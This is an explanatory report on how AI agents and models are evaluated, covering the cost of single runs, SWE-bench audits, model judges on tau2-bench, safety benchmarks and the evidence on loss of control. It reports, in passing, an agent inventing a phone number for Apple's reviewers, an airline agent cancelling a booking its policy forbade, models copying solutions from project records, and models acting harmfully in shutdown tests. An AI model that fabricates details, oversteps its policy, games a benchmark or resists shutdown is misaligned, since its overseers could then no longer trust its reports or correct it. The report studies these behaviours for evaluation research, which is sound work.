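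Kapoor and colleagues count two errors by the agent. It couldn't find login details it had already received, so a person had to step in. It also made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for the real one, which the researchers noticed only later. The published app has a sound switch that doesn't work, and a screenshot in its listing has formatting errors. An automatic test of whether the app reached the store would have recorded a success without detecting any of these problems. The researchers told Apple about the experiment four weeks before publishing their results, because others might soon use agents to submit thousands of apps.

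They also told the agent that they were evaluating it. This could spoil a test of honesty or obedience, since a model might behave better when it knows someone is watching. It matters less for a test of ability, because an agent that gets an app published has shown that it can, even if it knew it was being evaluated.

A single run gives almost no information about how often an agent would succeed. An agent that succeeds only one time in 20 could still do so on its first try. Repeating the experiment would help, but at up to $1,000 and ten days a run, few evaluators could do it hundreds of times. Conditions also change between runs. Apple may revise its review process, and a later agent may find a description of the earlier experiment online.

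Comparisons between models are weaker still. If a second agent had failed, it might have been because of a stricter reviewer or bad luck. Human help makes it harder to tell how much of the work each agent did. The records of a long task can also run to hundreds of millions of tokens, too many for anyone to read in full. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend stating in advance what kind of help is allowed, recording every intervention and publishing the logs for others to check.

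They also ask evaluators to be specific about what they are testing. In early 2026 an Anthropic researcher spent about $20,000 having Claude build a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. People disagreed sharply about the result. It was impressive evidence that agents can work productively for a long time, but less impressive as software, since users reported that it failed to compile a very simple program without extra setup.

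For the software company, one well-documented run might be enough to show that a model can build a product its managers had thought too difficult. If the company were choosing between two models for everyday bug fixes, it would learn more by testing them on the 200 old bug reports.

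## Scoring: automatic tests or expert judgement

After the software company's model has attempted the 200 old bugs, someone has to judge the repairs. Running the project's tests would take minutes, while maintainers would need 100 hours at half an hour per repair. But maintainers might notice problems that the tests don't cover, as close readers do in open-world evaluations. Researchers have compared the two methods on the same repairs, using SWE-bench and similar tasks.

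### How SWE-bench works

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the *SWE-bench* benchmark from the records of GitHub, a website where programmers publish code and discuss changes to it. A user reports a problem in an *issue*, and a programmer proposes a change in a *pull request*. If the project's maintainers accept the change, they *merge* it into the code.

The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's test files, which suggested that the programmer had written tests for the repair. They ran those tests on the code before and after the repair, and dropped any task in which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

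A model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the repair. It writes a patch, which is a set of edits to the code, without seeing the tests. A program applies the patch and runs two kinds of tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests check that the fault is gone, and the "pass-to-pass" tests check that everything else still works. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

Earlier coding benchmarks mostly used self-contained problems that a few lines of code could solve. SWE-bench used real faults in codebases that averaged 438,000 lines, but it still needed no human graders because the projects' programmers had already written tests. Researchers could add tasks from other Python projects with little manual work, and developers could rerun the tests on every new model. Models also had plenty of room to improve, since the best at the time, Claude 2, resolved only 1.96% of the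 issues.

However, the programmers had written each test to check one particular repair, and some tests rejected other good repairs. In one task, the issue reported that a function ignored a setting called "copy". The hidden test required a warning in the exact words that the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives this example and describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. OpenAI discarded every task in which any of its three reviewers saw a serious flaw, 68.3% in all, and selected 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Part of the rise may have come from easier tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar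 difficulty.

SWE-bench Verified scores became standard in announcements of new models. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) explains that the benchmark covers a narrow kind of work. Annotators estimated that about 90% of the tasks would each take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Most of the tasks are bug fixes, and nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django.

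### What maintainers would accept

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, compared tests with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all the original programmers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's researchers then read 15 of its patches, four of which had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting rules, and one did not implement the main functionality correctly. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish these patches, about a third of the time the original tasks took.

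The sample was very small, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers. Both projects also have stricter standards for documentation and testing than most software.

METR addressed some of these problems in a larger study in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues and said whether they would merge each one. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from AI, although they may sometimes have guessed. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient than usual.

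Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, for example, its adjusted rate would be 0.34 / 0.68, or 50%.

On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted merge rates (standard error 2.7 points) and 34.9 points higher than their unadjusted rates. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of issues, while maintainers would have merged its patches for about 23%, or 33% after adjustment.

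The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline, so the size of the gap is less certain than it looks. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points at the low end of that range and about 30 at the high end. In either case, the tests would still overstate what maintainers accept.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests. Some patches did not properly fix the reported problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The maintainers accepted only slightly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of Opus 4's rejected patches failed only on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

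METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use, and they may have recognized some of the old human patches. All the models are now more than a year old.

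The study also gives only weak evidence that the gap between test scores and merge rates is widening. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

The 68% baseline also raises doubts about treating maintainers' decisions as the truth. The maintainers rated about 85% of all the human patches as at least 80% of the way to a mergeable change, so many of the patches they rejected were close to acceptable. Reviewers can also overlook things that a test would catch. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined coding agents' fixes for performance problems, such as slow code, and found no association between including a test and being merged. Most of the tests in merged fixes also passed on the unrepaired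 code, so passing them was no evidence that the fix had worked. If the software company cares about speed, it should measure speed as well as asking its maintainers.

### OpenAI's audits

METR's studies were mainly about tests that accept bad work, but OpenAI found that many tests also reject good work. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* urged developers to stop reporting scores on the benchmark, which OpenAI had helped create. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limitations in the models.

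OpenAI picked 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a good solution didn't need. One test required a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and the remaining 5.1% had other problems.

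These percentages apply only to the tasks that were hard for o3, since the audit did not cover the rest. They amount to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. Brand and Denain had earlier checked 40 tasks that the leading systems had all failed, and estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was flawed.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. If tests wrongly reject patches as often as OpenAI's audit suggests, the true gap between tests and maintainers is smaller than 24.2 points. When METR's maintainers read 31 patches that had failed, they found a wrongly rejected one for only one of 27 issues, but METR had not chosen the patches at random.

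OpenAI also objected that models had seen the problems or solutions in training, which is called contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different developers, and all three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their original solutions. Flawed tests lower a score and contamination raises it, so a reader can't tell from the score which effect is larger.

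OpenAI recommended switching to *SWE-Bench Pro*, a newer benchmark in which Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had tried to avoid several of these problems. They based each task on the change between two consecutive versions of a project's code, and excluded small edits. The original solutions averaged 107 lines across four files. To reduce contamination, they used projects whose licences discourage companies from training on the code, and private code bought from startups. People rewrote the task descriptions, added lists of requirements, and named any functions that the tests expected. Of the 1,865 tasks, 731 are public.

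When SWE-Bench Pro came out in September 2025, GPT-5 had the best score on the public tasks, at 23.3%, according to the results page *SWE-Bench Pro* from Scale AI, the benchmark's developer. Within eight months, the best score had reached 80.3%. Part of this rise probably came from changes in the test conditions, since Scale AI recorded 36.3% for GPT-5 in later runs with no limit on cost and up to 250 steps per task.

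Critics found problems well before OpenAI did. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI's recommendation, described an audit of 100 random tasks done with Claude. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the work. In one task, users had to be able to register without an email address, but every test supplied one. In May, Datacurve checked 30 tasks with a model as the judge. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve concluded that SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. Datacurve had a commercial interest in the result because it makes a competing benchmark, and its judge may have made mistakes.

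OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July 2026. An automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation, but did not recommend a replacement.

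The faults included overly strict tests, vague or misleading descriptions, and tests that let incomplete work pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space where the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. The estimate could be too low, because nobody looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

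The audit makes the score of 80.3% hard to interpret. The best model passed about 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 tasks in the benchmark were sound. It must therefore have passed at least 105 that they considered broken. Some of these had tests that were too easy to pass. In others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or known the original solution. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark in June after finding that some models copied solutions from a project's records.

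### How many expert reviews are enough

A company could pay for a few expert reviews or run automatic tests on as many repairs as it likes. Testing more repairs reduces random error but not bias, which is how far off the score would be on average no matter how many repairs the company tested. A common way to compare the two methods is by expected squared error, which equals the bias squared plus the variance, a measure of random error.

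Suppose the company wants to know the model's adjusted merge rate, that METR's gap of 24.2 points is the bias of the tests, and that the baseline is exactly 68%. With unlimited testing, the variance is zero, and the squared error is

0.242² = 0.0586

Now suppose that maintainers review *n* repairs, each of a different bug. If they would accept a share *m* of all the model's repairs, the adjusted rate is *m* / 0.68, and the variance of the estimate is

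*m*(1 − *m*) / (0.68² × *n*)

The numerator is largest when *m* is one half, so the variance is at most 0.25 / (0.68² × *n*), or about 0.541 / *n*. This limit is 0.0601 with nine reviews, slightly worse than the tests, and 0.0541 with ten, slightly better. About ten independent expert reviews are therefore enough to do better than unlimited automatic grading.

With only ten reviews, the estimate could typically be off by as much as 23 points. To bring that down to 10 points, the company might need about 55 reviews, or 27 hours of maintainers' time. The reviews also have to be independent, because if one unusually strict maintainer does them all, the estimate will have its own bias.

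The number of reviews needed to beat the tests depends heavily on the size of the gap, which varied between METR's three projects. Three would be enough in pytest, where the gap was 43.1 points, but scikit-learn, with a gap of 18.3 points, would need 17. The software company won't know the gap for its own code until its maintainers have read some repairs.

### Combining tests and reviews

The company can also use the tests to get more out of each review. Suppose 120 of its 200 repairs pass, and the maintainers have time to read 40, chosen at random. A method called prediction-powered inference uses the repairs they read to correct the test scores of the rest. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate is

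λ × (average test score of the unread repairs) + average of (verdict − λ × test score) over the read repairs

where a pass or an acceptance counts as 1, a failure or a rejection counts as 0, and λ is the weight given to the tests. If λ is 0, the company ignores the tests. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the tests are biased.

Suppose that 25 of the 40 repairs the maintainers read had passed the tests, and that the maintainers accept 15 of the 40. The reviews alone give an acceptance rate of 37.5%. The test pass rate was 62.5% for the repairs they read and 59.4% (95 of 160) for the unread ones, so their sample was slightly better than average. With λ at 0.5, the estimate becomes 0.5 × 59.4% + 37.5% − 0.5 × 62.5%, or about 36%.

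This correction can also make the estimate less precise. The table shows the standard errors if the model's true pass rate is 60%, the maintainers would accept 35% of its repairs, and every acceptable repair passes the tests.

| How the company uses 40 reviews | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| Random repairs, ignoring the tests | 7.5 |
| Random repairs, corrected with λ = 1 | 7.9 |
| Random repairs, corrected with λ = 0.5 | 6.4 |
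| Only repairs that passed the tests | 5.1 |

In the last row, maintainers review only repairs that passed the tests, and the company multiplies the share they accept by the overall pass rate. This simple approach beats the more elaborate ones here, but it relies on the tests not rejecting good repairs. OpenAI's audits give reason to doubt that. The company could check by having maintainers read a few repairs that failed.

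*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) similarly recommends first using the scores to organize a simple human sample, then adding further corrections only if they improve the result enough to justify the extra work. The number of expert reviews saved depends on how well the tests predict the experts' verdicts. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of expert labels needed falls by about R², the share of the variation in verdicts that the automatic scores explain. In the company's example, R² is about 36%, so the company could save at most about a third of the reviews, and less with only 160 unread repairs.

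When there are very few human reviews, using them to correct automatic test scores can give worse results than ignoring the tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces a software tool for these corrections, therefore sets a minimum of 15 human labels.

### When automatic scores are better for ranking

If the company only wants to know which of two models is better, the bias matters much less. Suppose the tests overstate one model's merge rate by *b*₁ and the other's by *b*₂. The difference between their test scores is then the true difference plus *b*₁ − *b*₂. If both biases are 24 points, they cancel, and the difference is right even though both scores are far too high.

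Only random error remains, and tests can reduce it with little effort. With 500 tasks per model, the standard error of the difference is at most about 3.2 points. With ten expert reviews per model, it could be 33 points. To be sure of matching the tests' precision, the company would need about 1,080 reviews of each model, or more than 1,000 hours of work for both models.

The tests keep much of this advantage if the biases differ only slightly. If they differ by 5 points, it could take about 430 reviews per model to beat unlimited testing, but fewer than 30 would be enough if they differ by 20 points.

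Biases can differ by that much. Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark from the company Snorkel, reports a "basic" solve rate and a "tasteful" one, which also takes design and code quality into account. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, gives these results from July:

| Model | Basic | Tasteful | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 40.9 |
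| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 17.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% | 22.1 |

GPT-5.5 ranks first on the basic measure and last on the tasteful one, but the three Claude models rank in the same order on both. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but METR also found that GPT-5's weaknesses differed from those of the Claude models. A developer comparing two versions of its own model can probably rely on automatic tests for most decisions, as long as it hasn't trained the newer one to pass them. A buyer comparing models from different companies has more reason to pay for reviews.

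### When a model does the grading

Tests work well for code because a program can run it. For other work, such as customer service, companies often ask a language model to read a conversation transcript and decide whether the agent did its job. This is nearly as cheap as running tests, and the model can consider things that are hard to write a test for.

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) compared such judges with other methods on tau2-bench. There, an agent works for an airline or a shop, talks to a simulated customer, and follows a written policy on when it may change the database. Im ran two older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, through 90 tasks, for a total of 2,160 conversations.

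The benchmark's built-in scoring compares the final database with a stored correct version. Im compared this scoring with a GPT-4.1 mini judge that read the conversation and the agent's actions. He also used a trace check, a program that tests only whether the agent changed the database and whether the task called for a change.

In one conversation, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the policy does not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. The conversation fails on both the native score and the trace check, but the judge passes it.

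The judge was highly reliable, giving the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it graded the same conversation twice. But it agreed with the native score only 56.2% of the time, and it was much more lenient, passing 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the native score failed.

To find out which method was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 conversations without seeing the automatic verdicts. The table compares each method's verdicts with their labels for whether the agent handled the request correctly, and includes a stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol.

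| Method | Bad work passed | Good work failed | Net overstatement, in points | Forbidden changes passed, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 7.0% | 11.2% | −4.2 | 0 |
| Trace check | 21.6% | 1.9% | +19.7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 39.9% | 1.8% | +38.1 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 13.1% | 13.2% | −0.1 | 6 |

The first two columns of figures are shares of all conversations, so subtracting one from the other gives the bias in the overall success rate. By the same reasoning as before, but without a baseline adjustment, two expert reviews would beat unlimited grading by the GPT-4.1 mini judge. Beating native scoring could take about 140 reviews. These biases come from only 120 labelled conversations, so the numbers are rough.

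GPT-5.6 Sol's average was almost exactly right because its wrong passes and wrong fails cancelled out. But it was wrong about more than a quarter of the conversations, and it passed six of the 11 in which the agent made a forbidden change. It might therefore be useful for estimating an overall success rate, but not for deciding whether to allow a particular change.

Giving the judges the written policy did not solve the problem. The GPT-4.1 mini judge still passed all 11 forbidden changes. GPT-5.6 Sol caught all of them, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered fully correct.

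The trace check caught all 11 without using a model, although someone must specify in advance whether each request should lead to a change. It can't detect whether the agent made the right change, so it would pass an agent that cancelled the wrong customer's booking. Im recommends running it alongside a judge, but did not test a rule for combining their verdicts.

The human labels have weaknesses too. Both annotators worked for the same organization, and they often disagreed about whether the agent had followed the policy. After they met to clarify their criteria, they still disagreed on about a quarter of the conversations. The judge (with or without the policy), the trace check and the native score all matched their final labels on this question no better than a rule that always answered "yes". A company in this position may need to make its policy clearer before people or programs can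 grade compliance consistently.

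## Measuring safety: from refusal rates to risk

An automatic judge can estimate an agent's success rate well if its errors cancel out, but the few forbidden changes it misses may be the ones a company most needs to find.

Safety is harder to reduce to a count than capability, partly because harm depends on who uses a system and for what. The same chemistry lesson can help a student or a poisoner. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-5 with its predecessor GPT-2. GPT-5 is much more capable but arguably less safe, because it could help design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. GPT-2 would probably do worse on a test of refusals, since nobody trained it to refuse, but its answers would be of little use to an attacker. The biological misuse trials avoided this problem by measuring what people achieved with a model's help.

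Rare events also matter more in safety tests than in capability tests. One bad answer in 10,000 hardly changes a capability score, but if it helps someone poison a water supply, it may outweigh all the others. Tests are poor at finding such events. If a model refuses all 1,000 dangerous requests in a test, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is still about 3 in 1,000 (3 divided by the number of requests). At that rate, a service that receives a million such requests a year would have 3,000 failures. Evaluators can show that a model is able to do something with one success, but to show that its failure rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million requests without a failure. Even that result would hold only for requests like those in the test, so it would not prove that the danger is absent.

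### What safety benchmarks count

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They searched preprints and papers from leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics for "benchmark" together with words such as "safety", "bias" or "privacy", then checked the results by hand. Two authors tested the coding scheme on ten benchmarks and discussed every difference. The whole team then divided up the benchmarks, and a second author checked each one.

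They coded the benchmarks in batches and planned to stop when new batches showed no new kinds of practice. This happened after about 160 benchmarks, and they continued to 210 to make sure. The procedure is better for finding which problems exist than for estimating how common each one is, because a sample can include every kind of practice without being representative. The researchers describe their counts as indicative trends.

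They sorted the benchmarks by how well people already understood the risk and whether safety testers were looking for it.

| Kind of risk | Example of what a benchmark tests | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Documented, and already monitored ("known knowns") | Offensive answers to a fixed set of prompts | 170 |
| Expected, but not fully understood ("known unknowns") | New jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards | 33 |
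| Documented elsewhere, but overlooked in safety testing ("unknown knowns") | Failures in conditions unlike the training data | 5 |
| Unforeseen ("unknown unknowns") | Herd behavior that appears only when several models interact | 2 |

The last figure is low partly because benchmark answers are scored automatically. Evaluators must therefore decide beforehand what counts as a failure, which they can't do for a danger nobody has thought of. Expert probing and open-ended experiments are better for finding such dangers. Still, the table shows that a model could score well on most published safety tests without anyone having looked for a new kind of failure. Only 72 of the benchmarks came with a description of what they miss.

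Pass/fail rates were the main or only result for 166 benchmarks, or 79%. Such a rate gives the same score to a model that makes rude jokes 1% of the time and one that explains how to build a bomb 1% of the time. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those justified the levels, for example by citing earlier research or an industry standard. The others relied on the researchers' own judgement or a language model's ratings, or gave no reason. Without a justification, readers can't tell whether a harm at level 4 is twice as bad as one at level 2 or a thousand times as bad.

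### Refusal rates and real requests

Yu and colleagues propose adjusting a refusal rate for how often people make the kind of request in question:

estimated rate of harmful answers = (1 − refusal rate) × share of messages that make such requests

They take refusal rates from AIR-Bench 2024, whose risk categories come from government regulations and company policies. They take the share of messages from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which offered free, anonymous access to ChatGPT's models between April 2023 and May 2024 and collected a million conversations from users who agreed to have them published. OpenAI's moderation tool then sorted the toxic messages by type. The table shows the calculation for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024.

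| Category | Refusal rate | Share not refused | Share of messages | Harmful answers per 10,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.022 | 0.0005 | 0.1 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.049 | 0.0014 | 0.7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.152 | 0.0079 | 12 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 0.194 | 0.0593 | 115 |

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content differ by only about four percentage points, but the estimated rate of harmful answers is nearly ten times as high for the latter, because people request sexual content far more often.

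A shorter table in the same paper mixes up these two categories. It gives the share not refused as 0.194 for violence and 0.152 for sexual content, with results of 0.0115 and 0.0012. Multiplying those shares by each category's other figure would instead give 0.194 × 0.0079 ≈ 0.0015 for violence and 0.152 × 0.0593 ≈ 0.0090 for sexual content. The paper's full comparison of 20 models, which the table above follows, matches the refusal rates to the categories so that the arithmetic works. A reader relying on the shorter table would think violence was by far the larger problem, when it is the smaller one.

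The adjustment multiplies every model's failure rate in a category by the same number, so it can't change which model looks safest in that category, but it can change which looks safest across categories. The next table adds up the four categories for some of the models in the comparison.

| Model | Overall refusal rate | Rank | Harmful answers per 10,000 messages | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 84.7% | 1 | 116 | 1 |
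| Claude 3 Opus | 84.4% | 2 | 200 | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.8% | 3 | 197 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82.7% | 4 | 128 | 2 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 70.9% | 7 | 137 | 3 |

Llama 3 moves from seventh to third because it refuses sexual requests about as often as Haiku does, and those requests dominate the total. The overall refusal rate also covers other categories, so the two rankings don't measure quite the same thing. Still, a company choosing among these models would have to decide whether it wants the one that refuses the widest range of bad requests or the one that would produce the fewest bad answers on its own service.

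For the second choice, it would need figures from its own service. OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05% of users' messages in WildChat as toxic, compared with 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of chatbot conversations, and 0.16% in ShareGPT, which consists of conversations people chose to share. With ShareGPT's figures, Haiku would give about 1.6 harmful answers per 10,000 messages on sexual content and 0.9 on violence, so the gap between the categories would shrink from nearly tenfold to less than twofold. *ShareChat* (2025) found similar variation among commercial services, with an average toxicity score of 0.0407 for conversations with Claude and 0.0088 for those with Perplexity, an AI search service. Yu and colleagues are right that similar refusal rates can mean very different exposure, but the size of the difference depends on whose conversations they count.

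The measured rate of toxicity also depends on the detection tool. A second program, Detoxify, flagged 8.12% of users' messages in WildChat, but both tools flagged only 3.73%. When Zhao and colleagues read examples that only one tool had caught, most were toxic, so each tool probably misses many toxic messages.

The formula also combines two measures that define risky requests differently. A moderation tool may flag a novelist's love scene that a model has no reason to refuse, while the benchmark consists of requests that its designers considered risky. Test prompts may also be easier to refuse than what determined users write. Zhao and colleagues tracked seven jailbreak prompts circulating online and found that between 16% and 71% of uses produced toxic answers, depending on the prompt. The estimate leaves out any filters a company runs outside the model, which would lower the risk. It also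 leaves out harm that begins with an innocent request, such as a wrong dose in reply to a question about medicine.

### Adding severity

Haiku fails most often on sexual content, but violence and extremism are the larger risk if evaluators consider an average failure there more than 9.6 times as harmful. The ranking therefore depends on a judgement about severity, which is missing or unjustified in 196 of the 210 benchmarks.

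Money is one possible scale for severity. Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright violations by GPT-4 Turbo might cost a platform with 1,000 daily users who each send ten messages a day. On one benchmark, the model failed on 0.6% of copyright requests that used a jailbreak. About 1% of WildChat conversations contained one of the well-known jailbreak prompts. There were about 3,944 new copyright lawsuits a year in US federal courts against some two million takedown notices, so the researchers put the chance of a violation leading to a lawsuit at 0.2%. A typical court award was $31,591. The expected cost per year is then

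0.006 × 0.01 × 0.002 × 3,650,000 × $31,591 ≈ $14,000

Yu and colleagues round each factor to a power of ten, or to half a power for the last two, and get $10,000. They offer this result as an illustration because several factors are stand-ins. For example, they have no reliable figure for how many jailbreaks concern copyright, so they use the rate for all jailbreaks.

The typical award is also too low for estimating a company's expected cost, which depends heavily on very large awards. It is an average on a logarithmic scale, which reduces their influence. Yu and colleagues put an award two standard deviations above the typical one at about $2.9 million. If awards follow a lognormal distribution, which these figures suggest, the ordinary average would be about $400,000 and the expected yearly cost about $180,000, with most of that cost coming from a few rare, severe cases.

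The researchers also built a small benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. With experts' help, they converted severity levels from a clinical assessment tool into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. They multiplied each model's shortcomings by these weights and by estimates of how many teenagers have such conversations on each service. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave answers below the "good" standard 12.5% of the time, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol.

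Most of that difference reflects popularity. The researchers assumed that ChatGPT reaches 59% of teenagers and Claude 3%, or nearly 20 times as many. Since GPT-5.6 Sol's total burden was only 14 times Claude's, its burden per conversation was about 30% lower. A regulator deciding which service to examine first would want the total, whereas a parent choosing a chatbot would want the figure per conversation. Both figures are rough, because the researchers assumed how often teenagers have these conversations and used a language model as the grader. On 30 sampled answers, the grader's labels matched an expert's exactly 77% of the time.

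### Grading the evidence on loss of control

Evaluators can't use an event's frequency to calculate its risk if the event has never happened. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to assess the risk of loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) grades the quality of the existing evidence without trying to estimate a probability.

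The researchers chose 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. These include strategic deception, self-preservation (resisting being shut down), autonomous replication (a model copying itself to other computers) and situational awareness (such as knowing that it is being tested). Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 study-property pairs. Three of the researchers independently rated each pair on construct validity, content validity and external validity, and the majority rating was used. A study could be rated "reasonable" on construct validity only if it defined the property precisely, distinguished it from similar ones, and dealt with other explanations, such as a model repeating something it had memorized.

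| | Reasonable | Proceed with caution | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| Content validity | 1 | 24 | 0 |
| External validity | 0 | 24 | 1 |

One "insufficient" rating made a study's evidence "speculative". A study with at least two "reasonable" ratings and no "insufficient" ones made the property "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on what it found. Any other combination of ratings made the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible". Only one pair received two "reasonable" ratings, and that study found evidence against situational awareness.

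Tests of self-preservation show why so many ratings had to be interpreted with caution. In one study, models faced imminent shutdown and could keep pursuing their goals only by doing something harmful, and many did. They may have done so to survive, to solve the problem they were given, or to play a role the scenario suggested.

Uuk and colleagues concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible" and gave six of the eight properties the same grade. They graded situational awareness "weakly implausible" and autonomous replication "speculative", the latter because the only two studies of it disagreed. "Weakly plausible" describes the evidence and doesn't mean that the probability is low. Properties with that grade also had different amounts of evidence. Goal misgeneralization (pursuing an unintended goal that happened to work in training) rested on one study and strategic deception on seven.

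The ratings involve considerable judgement. All three raters agreed on 60% of them, and a common measure of agreement beyond chance was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect. That measure is pushed down because most ratings were "caution", and an alternative designed for such cases gave 0.67. When the researchers considered how a stricter rater might have scored the studies, only strategic deception kept its grade of "weakly plausible". A more generous rater would have changed situational awareness from "weakly implausible" to "weakly plausible".

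The assessment covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it reveals little about current models. Better studies could raise some of the grades, but perhaps not all. To test autonomous replication with strong external validity, researchers might have to let a model try to escape onto the real internet, which no responsible laboratory would do. Uuk and colleagues suggest that evidence on the most dangerous properties may not improve much, at least until an incident occurs.

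### Counting incidents after release

Once a system is in use, people can count what goes wrong. They have done this with driverless cars for years. California has required companies to report *disengagements*, in which a test car leaves its self-driving mode, often because a human driver takes over. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports. The company with the lowest numbers does not necessarily have the safest cars, as Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*.

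A disengagement is a weak sign of danger. A company that tells its test drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will report more disengagements than one whose drivers wait, and its testing may be safer. California's Department of Motor Vehicles describes the reports as records of each company's activity, not as a comparison between companies.

Crashes are closer to what people care about, but a fleet that drives ten times as far has ten times as many chances to crash, so a comparison needs the mileage. It also needs to account for where the cars drove. In this invented example, both fleets cover a million miles:

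| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway miles | 900,000 | 200,000 |
| Freeway crashes | 9 | 1 |
| City miles | 100,000 | 800,000 |
| City crashes | 5 | 32 |
| **Crashes per million miles** | **14** | **33** |

Fleet A has fewer than half as many crashes overall as Fleet B. But Fleet B has a lower crash rate both on freeways (0.5 per 100,000 miles against 1) and in the city (4 against 5). It looks worse overall because it does most of its driving in the city, where crashes are more common. Differences in the weather, the time of day and the human drivers chosen for comparison can skew results in the same way.

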